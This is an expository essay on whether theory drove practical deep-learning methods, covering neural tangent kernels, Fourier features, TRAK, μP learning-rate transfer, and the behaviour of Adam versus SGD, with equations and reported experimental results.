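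Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, ran a much larger comparison, changing one training practice at a time. The kernel was more accurate than plainly trained networks for fully connected designs (58.05% to 47.82%) and unpooled convolutional ones (66.64% to 56.68%), but less accurate for pooled ones (76.97% to 80.26%). Its lead for fully connected designs came mostly from the noise that random starting weights add to a single network's predictions, rather than from what the kernel could learn. Averaging the predictions of 64 networks raised their accuracy to about 58%, level with the kernel.

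In unpooled convolutional networks that put the $1/\sqrt{n}$ factor outside the weights, as kernel theorists do, weight decay and early stopping raised accuracy from 60.73% to 75.85%, above the kernel's 66.78%. Lee and colleagues found that weight decay and large learning rates break the correspondence between network and kernel, even when the network is wide. Developers commonly use both, so training a network well usually also makes it behave less like the kernel.

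The comparison did yield one practical suggestion. Weight decay helped networks with the theorists' scaling by up to six points more than networks with the standard scaling. Lee and colleagues brought the benefit to standard networks by multiplying each layer's weight decay by the width of its input. But they got the idea from a measurement, not from the kernel equations.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Computing the kernel for a pooled network on all of CIFAR-10 typically took about 1,200 GPU-hours. The time to compute the kernel grows with the square of the number of examples, and the time to solve the regression grows with the cube.

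### The missing ingredient

The limiting kernel depends on the network's depth, nonlinear function and starting variance, but not on the training labels. The kernel therefore assigns two photographs the same similarity whether the task is to tell cats from dogs or indoor scenes from outdoor ones. A real network can change its internal representation to suit the task, which is called feature learning. *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) made the same objection to infinitely wide Bayesian networks, whose kernels are also fixed in advance.

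Chizat and colleagues demonstrated the difference on a problem with a known answer. They generated data from a small "teacher" network with three hidden units and trained a larger "student" network to imitate it. When the student started from small weights, its units turned toward the teacher's three directions. Large starting weights made training lazy, so the student fitted the training points with tiny changes to its weights and its units didn't turn toward those directions. With 100-dimensional inputs, the student's test error rose as the starting weights grew.

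Infinite width can still be a useful idealization. The $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum is a choice, and if it is replaced with $1/m$, the features do change in the limit, which is the starting point for μP. Simon and colleagues now list the contrast between lazy and "rich" learning as an example of what the field has learned from studying limits. The fixed kernel has also influenced methods directly, in settings where feature learning matters less or has already happened.

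### Fourier features

In computer graphics, developers sometimes store an image or a three-dimensional scene in the weights of a small network. The network takes a position and returns the colour or density there. If the network is trained on raw coordinates, it produces a blurry picture.

Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, used the kernel to explain the blur. Fine detail consists of high-frequency patterns, and for these the kernel's eigenvalues are tiny, so training takes impractically long to learn them. Their remedy is to replace the position $v$ by a list of waves before it enters the network:

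$$\gamma(v) = [\cos(2\pi Bv),\ \sin(2\pi Bv)]$$

Each row of the matrix $B$ sets the frequency and direction of one wave. The inner product of $\gamma(v_1)$ and $\gamma(v_2)$ is a sum of cosines of $v_1 - v_2$, so the kernel now depends only on the offset between two points and works the same way in every part of the image. The size of the entries in $B$ controls how quickly similarity falls off with distance. If the entries are too small, the picture stays blurry, and if they are too large, the network fills the gaps between training points with spurious detail. In experiments on one-dimensional signals, the kernel equations accurately predicted both effects.

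The idea of feeding in waves was older, however. Two earlier projects, one of them the scene-rendering method NeRF, had found by experiment that a fixed set of waves, called a positional encoding, sharpened the results. What Tancik and colleagues added was a version with random frequencies drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They scored image quality in decibels, where higher is better:

| Input to the network | Natural images | Images of text | Simplified NeRF |
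|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 19.32 | 18.40 | 22.41 |
| Positional encoding | 24.95 | 27.57 | 25.28 |
| Random Gaussian frequencies | 25.57 | 30.47 | 25.48 |

Most of the improvement came from a kind of encoding that developers already used and the theory explained afterward. The Gaussian version improved results considerably on text but very little on NeRF. "Prompted" describes the theory's role in that version better than "steered". The kernel equations could be used to choose the best frequencies only for small one-dimensional problems, so Tancik and colleagues chose the scale for real tasks by trying many values. They also trained with the Adam optimizer, which the equations don't cover. The shape of the frequency distribution mattered little, so the derivation had not singled out the Gaussian either.

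### Tracing a prediction to its training data

The direct approach to data attribution is to retrain the model on many random subsets of its training examples and see how the output changes, which can require training tens of thousands of models. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of that retraining with a kernel calculation.

TRAK expands the network to first order around its final weights rather than its initial ones. The network can then be treated as logistic regression, a simple classifier for which statisticians have long had a formula for the effect of leaving out one example. Its inputs are the network's gradients, which have one entry per weight, so TRAK compresses them with a random projection that roughly preserves their inner products. It then averages the results over several trained models and shrinks small scores to zero. Because the expansion comes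 after training, the gradients reflect the features the network has learned, avoiding the main weakness of the original kernel.

To test the scores, Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 random halves of the data and checked how well the scores predicted the ranking of the networks' outputs. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK matched the retraining approach with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

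Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, describe TRAK as widely used and analyse why it works. They find that the error from the linear approximation can be as large as the influence being measured, and that the random projection adds another large error. TRAK therefore often gets the exact order of the training examples wrong. It still separates examples with a strong influence from those with a weak one, because the true gap between them is so wide, and that is enough to find the examples that mattered most. The main proofs assume fewer weights than training examples, which is unusual in deep learning, but the experiments agree with the proofs.

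TRAK also counts as "prompted" because the kernel view came first and shaped the method. But the method seems to succeed because it doesn't need the kernel approximation to be accurate. Park and colleagues dropped two terms from the leave-one-out formula after finding that the terms made little difference, and they note that an older technique, influence functions, leads to the same single-model score.

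TRAK offers indirect evidence on whether fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a narrower task, is nearly linear. There is some reason to expect this, since the model already has useful features and its weights may not need to move far. The language task in the comparison used BERT, a language model that Park and colleagues had fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and TRAK's scores predicted its behaviour well. But an expansion around the final weights only describes the model near those weights, so it can work even if the model's features changed considerably during fine-tuning. BERT is also tiny by 2026 standards.

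## Carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one

A fixed kernel is little help in training a large language model. One training run can take weeks or months, which is too long to try ten learning rates at full size and keep the best, so the settings have to come from smaller models.

Copying a learning rate unchanged from a small network to a large one can fail badly. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, at widths from 256 to 8,192, with the usual starting variance of $1/n$. The best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten over that range. The best rate for the smallest network gave the largest one very poor results or made its training diverge. Their remedy was μP, the one clear application that Chan counted.

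### From one hidden layer to many

The fixed kernel comes from dividing the sum over $m$ hidden units by $\sqrt m$. Dividing by $m$ leads to a different limit:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x)$$

The derivative of the output with respect to $a_j$ is now $\phi(w_j\cdot x)/m$, so with an unchanged learning rate the units of a wide network would hardly move. If the developer multiplies the learning rate by $m$, each $a_j$ moves by about $\eta$ per step. Each move changes the output by about $\eta/m$, and the $m$ changes add up to about $\eta$. The units and the output both change at a pace that doesn't depend on width, so the network still learns features in the limit.

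Researchers call this the mean-field limit. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) compared the hidden units to particles in a gas and proved that, with many units and small steps, the density of the gas follows an equation that does not include the number of units. In one experiment, they trained 800 units to tell apart two clouds of points with the same centre and different spreads, and the lengths of the weight vectors followed the equation closely. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (2018) belongs to the same line of work. Mei and colleagues used their equation to study whether training converges, but because it does not depend on the number of units, it also suggests that a learning rate tuned on a narrow network should suit a wide one.

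Deep networks are harder because their middle layers have $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs, and both numbers grow. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, considered every rule in which the starting weights and learning rates scale as powers of the width. They proved that if training is stable and changes the network's output, the infinitely wide network either learns features or reduces to a fixed kernel, but not both. PyTorch's default scaling is unstable in the limit unless the learning rate falls as 1/width, in which case it gives a fixed kernel, though networks of ordinary width trained this way do learn features. Exactly one rule lets every layer change as much as possible without making training unstable, and Yang and Hu named it the maximal update parameterization. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

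Their proofs use Tensor Programs, a technique Yang had developed in earlier papers. The theorist writes out a whole training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied entry by entry. In a wide network, the entries of each signal behave like independent draws from one distribution, and a general theorem shows how to calculate that distribution at each step from the earlier ones. To test a prediction of the theory, Yang and Hu trained ReLU networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 at increasing learning rates. As predicted, the highest rate that still worked fell as 1/width under standard scaling and stayed constant under μP.

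### The rule for Adam

Yang and Hu covered plain gradient descent, but developers train language models with Adam. This optimizer divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so every weight moves by about $\eta$ per step, whether its gradient is large or small.

A short calculation shows what this does to a hidden unit $y = \sum_{j=1}^n W_j x_j$ whose inputs have size about 1. With the usual random starting weights, of size about $1/\sqrt n$, the terms mostly cancel and $y$ has size about 1. The gradient for $W_j$ is the correction $g$ arriving at the unit times the input $x_j$, so the first Adam step is about $-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(x_j)$. On the same input, the step changes the unit's value by

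$$\Delta y \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\sum_{j=1}^n |x_j|$$

The terms in this sum don't cancel, because each weight has moved in the direction that matches its own input. The total change is therefore about $\eta n$. With $\eta = 0.001$, one step changes the unit by about 0.26 at width 256 and by about 8 at width 8,192, which is far larger than the original signal. To keep the change the same at every width, the hidden-layer learning rate must fall as $1/n$. This assumes that later inputs also line up with the update.

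The embedding layer's learning rate should stay constant as the width grows, because the layer looks up one list of $n$ numbers for each word or word fragment and never adds over the width. The output layer does add over $n$ inputs, so its rate falls as $1/n$. Its starting weights must also shrink faster than usual, with a variance of $1/n^2$. Training moves each hidden signal up or down according to the sign of its output weight, so the effects on the output all add. With the usual output weights of size $1/\sqrt n$, hidden changes of size 1 would produce an output change of size $\sqrt n$.

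Suppose a developer tunes a transformer of width 256, finds that a learning rate of 0.0032 is best, and wants to train one 32 times wider, at width 8,192.

| Layer | Learning rate at 256 | Learning rate at 8,192 | Starting standard deviation at 256 | Starting standard deviation at 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | Any fixed value | Same value |
| Hidden | 0.0032 | 0.0001 | 0.0625 | 0.0110 |
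| Output | 0.0032 | 0.0001 | 0.0625 | 0.0020 |

No single learning rate would work for every layer of the large network. At 0.0032, one step would change its hidden signals 32 times as much as in the small network, while at 0.0001, the embeddings would learn 32 times too slowly. μP also changes the attention layers, which score how well two positions match by multiplying two lists of $d$ numbers entry by entry and summing the results. The usual recipe divides the score by $\sqrt d$, which is right for unrelated lists, but μP divides it by $d$ because training makes the lists correlated.

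*Tensor Programs V* derived the Adam rule with informal arguments of this kind. Yang and Etai Littwin published the formal theory for Adam and similar optimizers a year later, in *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023).

### Tuning BERT and GPT-3 by proxy

The μTransfer procedure in *Tensor Programs V* is to set up the large model in μP, tune a small version of it and copy the settings to the large model. On a German-to-English translation task, the small version had 4 million weights and the target had 40 million. The team ran each kind of search 25 times with the same computing budget, because a single search can do well by luck. Tuning the target directly gave a median translation score (BLEU, where higher is better) of 35.00, and a quarter of the searches scored below 33.62. With μTransfer the median was 35.33, and a quarter scored below 35.27. The main benefit was reliability, because the budget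 covered 64 combinations of settings on the small model but only 5 on the target.

For BERT, they tried 256 combinations of settings on a model of 13 million weights and used the best one for both published sizes. The search took about as much compute as training the larger size, BERT-large (350 million weights), once. BERT-large's test loss fell from 1.731 with the published settings to 1.683, and its accuracy on a standard test of logical inference (MNLI) rose from 86.3% to 87.0%. When they copied settings from the small model without μP's scaling, training diverged. That result is stronger evidence for μP than the gain over the published settings, because the comparison changes only the scaling.

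The largest test transferred settings from a model with 40 million weights to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The μTransfer model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and did about as well overall as the published GPT-3 model twice its size. The paper reports two flaws in the comparison. The rerun mistakenly used an older way of encoding word positions, and the μTransfer model used more precise arithmetic because its training kept diverging without it. Either could account for some of the difference.

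The team also ran the procedure backwards. A separate model with 6 billion weights kept diverging midway through training. They translated its settings down to a model with 100 million weights, reproduced the failure there, and fixed it by retuning the small model.

μTransfer has limits, some of which theory predicts. It does not cover settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, because the right amount depends on how much data there is as well as on the model. Transfer across depth, batch size and training length had no theory behind it, only experiments, and transfer across depth failed for one common arrangement of the normalization layers. *Tensor Programs V* also leaves a puzzle open. The small model has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, yet if it behaved like the large model in every respect there would be no reason to train the large one.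 The best learning rate must settle down much sooner than the loss does as width grows, and the theory did not explain why.

### Who uses it

*Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists language models whose published recipes used some variant of μP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. Falcon-H1 is a loose fit because, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), its developers tuned 35 separate multipliers to keep training stable and improve performance, not to carry a learning rate from small models to large ones.

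There is much less evidence about closed recipes. Kosson and colleagues note that the GPT-4 report cites the μTransfer paper, that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest it used μP, and that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4. The citation shows only that OpenAI knew of the method, which was already clear because its employees helped write the μTransfer paper. The Grok-2 files are better evidence because they describe an actual model.

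In the clearest recent case, *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the Korean company Kakao tuned the learning rate on a small model and used μP to carry it over to a model four times as wide, with 155 billion weights. The large model is a mixture of experts, in which each token (a word or word fragment) passes through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, so only 17 billion weights are active at a time. Its loss had no spikes during training on 10 trillion tokens, and it compares well with other models of its kind. The team could not test a range of learning rates at full size, so they could not confirm that the one they used was the best.

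### Does it work for the reason given?

Kosson and colleagues tested the assumption that an update lines up with later inputs. They trained LLaMA-style language models and measured how strongly each layer's updates act on its inputs, compared with how strongly its existing weights do. At the start, the weights are random and the update is well aligned, so this ratio grows with width as $\sqrt n$, and μP's scaling exactly cancels the growth. In their runs, the ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width. After that, wide networks no longer need smaller relative updates, so μP's correction is wrong.

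Batch size is part of the explanation. With a batch of one example, plain gradient descent produces an update perfectly aligned with that example. The LLaMA runs averaged over about a million tokens per step, in layers with at most 6,144 inputs, so the combined contributions of the other tokens outweighed any one token's own. The infinite-width theory instead assumes a width far larger than the batch.

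Learning rates transferred anyway, and Kosson and colleagues attribute this mostly to weight decay. AdamW, the usual form of Adam with weight decay, multiplies the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\lambda$ is the decay setting. In a long run, growth from the updates balances shrinkage from the decay, and the size of each update relative to the weights settles at a level proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. Suppose μP divides $\eta$ by 32 for the wide network. If $\lambda$ stays the same, the wide network's updates settle at less than a fifth of their relative size in the narrow one. In a variant called independent weight decay, the developer also multiplies $\lambda$ by 32, and the updates settle at the same relative size in both networks.

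Several teams had already found in experiments that learning rates transfer well only with the independent variant of weight decay, and Kosson and colleagues confirmed this on a model with a billion weights. So later in training, transfer depends on weight decay undoing what μP prescribes.

That leaves μP with an effect early in training, when it makes the wide network's updates smaller. Developers already get a similar effect from warmup, which starts training at a low learning rate and raises it. Kosson and colleagues therefore removed μP's scaling and strengthened the warmup. Lengthening the usual gradual increase from 10% of the run to 50% did not make the learning rate transfer well. Adding a warmup factor that started low and rose exponentially did, although it needed some tuning and was a little less stable at high learning rates. They still consider μP with independent weight decay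 a sound recipe, but for most of the run the original derivation does not explain why it works.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) examines which ingredient of μP matters. Kalra and Barkeshli compared μP with a standard setup in which all layers share a learning rate that falls as $1/n$. The two differ in four ways: the embedding learning rate, the learning rate of the normalization layers, the starting variance of the output layer and the attention scaling. They trained all 16 combinations. Giving the standard setup a constant embedding learning rate made it transfer about as well as μP, and lowering μP's embedding learning rate brought back the instabilities of the standard setup. The other three changes contributed little.

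This result supports part of the derivation. In the calculation, the embedding layer is the one whose learning rate should not fall as the network widens, and *Tensor Programs V* had warned that lowering a single learning rate with width would leave the embeddings barely trained. The result also shows that much of the rule was unnecessary. Kosson and colleagues report that Katie Everett and others had already found in 2024 experiments that learning rates transfer equally well or better with standard starting weights and standard attention, once each layer has its own learning rate.

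### Fitting a formula instead

The rival method needs no theory of training. The developer finds the best learning rate for many small models, fits a formula and extrapolates it. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this with mixture-of-experts models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion weights. For a model with $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens, they obtained

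$$\eta = 38.46\;N^{-0.2219}\;D^{-0.3509}$$

Doubling the model's size lowers the learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22%. The original μP rule has no term for the amount of data.

Zhou and colleagues then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted formula and once with μTransfer from a model with 2 billion weights. The formula gave clearly better scores on English and Chinese knowledge tests at both sizes. This is strong evidence against their version of μTransfer, but weaker evidence against the width rule. Growing from 2 billion to 4 billion weights by width alone requires at most doubling the width, so the width rule made only a small adjustment. Their version also relied on newer rules to extrapolate from a shorter training run to a longer one, and those rules may have caused the lower scores.

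Zhou and colleagues also tuned the learning rates of the embeddings and other parts separately and gained almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. However, they started from the best single learning rate at each size and looked for improvements, whereas Kalra and Barkeshli studied how the best rate and the stability of training change with width. A developer with the resources to find the best single rate at the target size may not need a separate one for the embeddings. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same models.

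Kim and colleagues combined the two methods. They used μP for width and fitted a formula only for training length, extrapolating from runs of up to about 500 billion tokens to 10 trillion. They estimate that searching over model sizes as well would have taken nearly five times as much computation. The final run needed about 98 times the computation of their search, so μP reduced tuning from about 5% of the final run's computation to about 1%.

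### New architectures

A derivation is more useful than a fitted formula if it can predict the right settings for an untried design, and μP has a mixed record of doing so.

The oldest gap in the theory concerns networks of different depths. The sixth paper in Yang's series proposed a rule for depth in 2024 but did not cover the standard residual block. Nolan Dey and colleagues later proposed a different rule, CompleteP, which also covers weight decay. Their experiments contradicted the earlier rule and so corrected the theory. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since derived the CompleteP scalings from a condition on how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. Kim and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their small and large models the same number of layers.

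Chickering and colleagues also studied grouped-query attention, which saves memory by making several attention heads share some of their weights. Developers usually check an implementation of μP by training for a few steps at several widths and confirming that the signals change by the same amount. The original μP passed this check with grouped-query attention, but the best learning rate still shifted. They derived a correction that multiplies the learning rate of the shared weights by $(1+\sqrt r)/2$ when $r$ heads share them, or by 1.5 for four heads. This improved the transfer, though they found it noisy and advise caution.

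Seo and colleagues found the opposite in models that mix attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward. These layers fall outside the Tensor Programs theory, and every scaling rule Seo and colleagues tried failed the usual check. Yet with the original μP, the same learning rate was best at every width for all seven designs they compared. The best learning rate drifted under a rule that other researchers had derived for state-space layers. That rule was derived for plain gradient descent and a running summary that grows with the network, but in practice developers use AdamW and keep the summary at a fixed size. Seo and colleagues suggest that Adam already balances the model's different parts by giving every weight a step of similar size.

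In mixture-of-experts models, Kim and colleagues increased the number of experts along with the width, and the best learning rate stayed the same up to eight times the original width. Because both changed together, the experiment can't show whether μP would keep the best learning rate the same if only the number of experts grew.

### Could a sweep have found the same rule?

Chan suspected that a toy model or plain experiments would have produced μP without the heavy mathematics. The calculation for one hidden unit supports Chan on the toy model, since it gives the $1/n$ rule in a paragraph and needs no theorem about infinite width. *Tensor Programs V* itself explains the problem with a two-layer linear network. But the one-unit calculation is still a derivation, which extends the arithmetic of the old variance rules by one training step.

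The second half is less convincing, because Daniel Park and colleagues had already tried. In 2019 they measured how the best ratio of learning rate to batch size changes with width under plain gradient descent. According to *Tensor Programs V*, they found that the ratio stayed constant in standard networks without batch normalization, but that this pattern did not hold in networks with normalization. A search over a single learning rate can find only the best compromise between layers that need different rates. Separate searches for every layer at every width could have revealed how the layers differ, but they would have taken far more compute, and an experimenter would have needed some reason to suspect the embeddings.

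Theory came first in this case. Yang and Hu published μP in 2020 to explain feature learning, and the tests of learning-rate transfer came afterwards. Their derivation also singled out one rule. But the reason given for that rule holds only early in training, and long runs with AdamW need a form of weight decay that later cancels μP's scaling, so the method as developers now use it counts as "prompted". The constant learning rate for embeddings fits "steered" better, and the case would be secure if Zhou and colleagues had also found that it helped.

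## Choosing an adaptive optimizer and a learning-rate schedule

μP tells a developer how to rescale Adam's learning rate, but it takes for granted that the developer uses Adam and has a plan for changing the rate during the run. Adam's ancestor, AdaGrad, came straight out of a theorem. Several of the later changes that made it work on deep networks did not.

### From a regret bound to Adam

Theorists often treat training as a repeated game. At step $t$ the algorithm commits to weights $x_t$ and only then receives the loss function $f_t$ of the next batch. Its regret after $T$ steps is its total loss minus that of the best fixed weights in hindsight:

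$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x)$$

The algorithm succeeds if its average regret, $R_T/T$, shrinks to zero.

Suppose every loss is convex, meaning that its graph never curves downward, so it has no false minima. For a single weight that stays within a distance $D$ of its best value, gradient descent with a fixed learning rate $\alpha$ has regret of at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\alpha} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T g_t^2$$

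where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$. The bound is smallest at $\alpha = D/\sqrt{\sum g_t^2}$. Nobody knows that sum in advance, so AdaGrad, which John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer published in 2011, uses the gradients so far and keeps a separate sum for each weight $i$:

$$x_{t+1,i} = x_{t,i} - \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\sum_{s\le t} g_{s,i}^2}}\; g_{t,i}$$

After 10,000 steps, a weight that received a gradient of 1 every time has a learning rate of $\alpha/100$. A weight tied to a word that has appeared only once still has the full rate $\alpha$, so the network can learn quickly from the word's next appearance.

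The sum never shrinks, however, and in deep networks, where most weights get a gradient at every step, it soon brings learning almost to a halt. Geoffrey Hinton proposed a practical fix, RMSProp, in a 2012 online lecture. It replaces the sum with a moving average that gradually forgets old gradients. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, averaged the gradient itself as well:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

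$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

"Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" recommends $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so $v_t$, the running average of squared gradients, covers roughly the last thousand steps. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

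Only parts of Adam come from theory. The separate scale for each weight and the square root come from AdaGrad's regret bound, while the forgetting comes from practice. Theory also steered one small part of the design, the corrections in the second line, which come from a short calculation. Both averages start at zero, so if the typical squared gradient is steady, $v_t$ is $1-\beta_2^t$ times what it should be, and dividing by that factor corrects it. Without the corrections, the first step would use $m_1 = 0.1g$ and $\sqrt{v_1} \approx 0.032|g|$, making it about three times too long. Kingma and Ba found in experiments that omitting the correction often made training diverge when $\beta_2$ was close to 1.

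Kingma and Ba also stated a theorem that Adam's average regret vanishes on convex losses if the learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt t$ and $\beta_1$ decays to zero. They acknowledged that the theorem did not apply to neural networks, and it was false even for convex losses.

### The rare large gradient

Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, disproved the theorem with a counterexample that has a single weight $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. At each step the loss is linear in $x$, and its slope cycles through $C$, $-1$ and $-1$, where $C$ is greater than 2. The slopes in each cycle sum to a positive number, so $x=-1$ minimizes the total loss.

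Let $C=3$, $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$. Once $v$ settles into a cycle, the moves are as follows, in multiples of the learning rate.

| Slope | $v$ | Move under gradient descent | Move under Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −3.00 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +1.00 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| Whole cycle | | −1.00 | +0.68 |

Adam divides the large gradient by its own size, and that gradient's influence then fades so quickly that the next steps, in the wrong direction, are nearly full size. Adam ends at $x=1$, the worst available point. A $\beta_2$ of 0.1 is unusually small, but Reddi and colleagues got the same failure with $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$ by making the large gradient rarer, with a slope of 1,010 once every 101 steps and $-10$ otherwise.

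The proof assumed that $\sqrt{v_t}/\alpha_t$ never falls, which means that the effective learning rate never rises. This is true of AdaGrad, whose sum of squared gradients can only grow. But in the table, $v$ drops from 8.21 to 1.07 within a cycle, so the effective rate almost triples.

Their repair, AMSGrad, divides by the largest $v$ so far. In the example, this divides every move by about 2.86, and the cycle adds up to $-0.35$, in the right direction. AMSGrad also did better than Adam in their tests on small image classifiers. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found that AMSGrad's proof needed repair because it treated a changing $\beta_1$ as constant. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) later gave a simple non-convex loss on which AMSGrad settles at a local maximum.

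Developers mostly stayed with Adam rather than adopting AMSGrad, probably because the failure AMSGrad prevents seldom showed up in real training and its fix has a drawback. With AMSGrad, one unusually large gradient lowers a weight's learning rate for the rest of the run.

### Constants that suit the problem

The standard settings lie inside the region where the disproof applies, which is $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used 0.9 and 0.95. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, explain why this did no harm. Reddi and colleagues fixed the two constants first and then built a problem to defeat them, whereas a developer has a fixed problem and tunes the constants to it. If the data form $n$ batches, Adam provably gets close to a point where the gradient vanishes, provided that $\beta_1<\sqrt{\beta_2}$ and

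$$\beta_2 \ge 1 - O\!\left(\frac{1-\beta_1^n}{n^5}\right)$$

The formula is useless for setting $\beta_2$ directly, because with 1,000 batches it would put $\beta_2$ within about $10^{-15}$ of 1, up to a constant factor, and Zhang, Li and colleagues do not claim that the threshold is tight. But it does suggest that smaller batches, which make $n$ larger, need a larger $\beta_2$. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026) confirms this on handwritten digits and cites several teams that found the same with language models. One team called raising $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.999 "essential" at small batch sizes. These reports agree with the theory, which first appeared in 2022, but that doesn't show that the theory led anyone to the setting.

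*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) has since strengthened the disproof by showing that, for any fixed constants, Adam fails on a repeating cycle of slopes $2+\delta$, $-1$, $-1$ if $\delta$ is small enough. With constants of 0.9 and 0.95, however, this failure does little harm. The paper's formulas then require $\delta$ to be below about 0.003, so the slopes nearly cancel, and the average loss per step at the worst point is less than 0.002 higher than at the best.

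### Why Adam wins on language

None of this explains why Adam trains language models so much better than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using gradients from random batches, usually averaged as in $m_t$. An early explanation was that text produces occasional extreme gradients and Adam handles them better. *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) tested this by computing each gradient from the whole dataset, which removes the noise. The gap stayed the same or grew. Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, closed most of the gap.

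Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, blamed rare words. In their toy model, each word $k$ has its own weight $w_k$ and contributes $\tfrac12 \pi_k w_k^2$ to the loss, where $\pi_k$ is the word's frequency. Gradient descent gives

$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}$$

Let $\pi_k$ be the frequency of the $k$-th most common word. Under gradient descent, a learning rate much above $1/\pi_1$ makes the most common word's weight unstable, so the model learns a word a thousand times rarer about a thousand times more slowly. Each rare word matters little on its own, but together they make up a large share of any text, so the average loss falls slowly. Sign descent avoids this slowdown because $\pi_k$ cancels out of the update.

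To test this, they gave image data the same imbalance by stamping barcodes on existing images of handwritten digits, creating about 10,000 new classes with five examples each. Gradient descent, which had fitted the original data easily, made almost no progress on the new half, while Adam learned both halves. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped SGD. They do not claim that imbalance is the only cause.

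Zhang's thesis examines the loss's curvature instead. The Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, records how the slope for one weight changes when another weight moves. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which works best when most entries linking different weights are small. On random quadratic losses with a dense Hessian, Adam does worse than gradient descent. In transformers, the Hessian becomes nearly block-diagonal during training, with strong links only within small groups of weights. Curvature differs greatly between these groups, so a single learning rate suits few of them.

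Batch size complicates both accounts. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) carefully tuned SGD on a language model with 160 million weights. SGD matched Adam when the batch held 64 sequences but fell far behind at 1,024. With a batch of 16 and 850,000 steps, SGD slightly beat Adam even on a model with a billion weights. The gap between the optimizers changed with batch size even though the text was just as unbalanced and the architecture was the same.

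*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, by Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), is the broadest test so far. They trained a language-model architecture on human DNA, which has a vocabulary of five symbols, four of them about equally common. SGD still ended with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's, so rare words are not necessary for the gap. Attention is not necessary either, since the gap remained when they replaced it with convolutions. Modernizing a vision transformer and clipping its gradients removed 93% of the gap that Kunstner and colleagues had found on unbalanced images. Conversely, giving an image network a different normalization, a smoother nonlinear function and a different kind of convolution turned a 13% advantage for SGD into a 12% advantage for Adam.

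In nearly every setting tested, larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD toward Adam, but the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on both the data and the architecture. One experiment still supports the rare-word explanation for text. Using Adam only for a language model's output layer, which has a separate list of weights for each word, closed 69% of the gap between the two optimizers.

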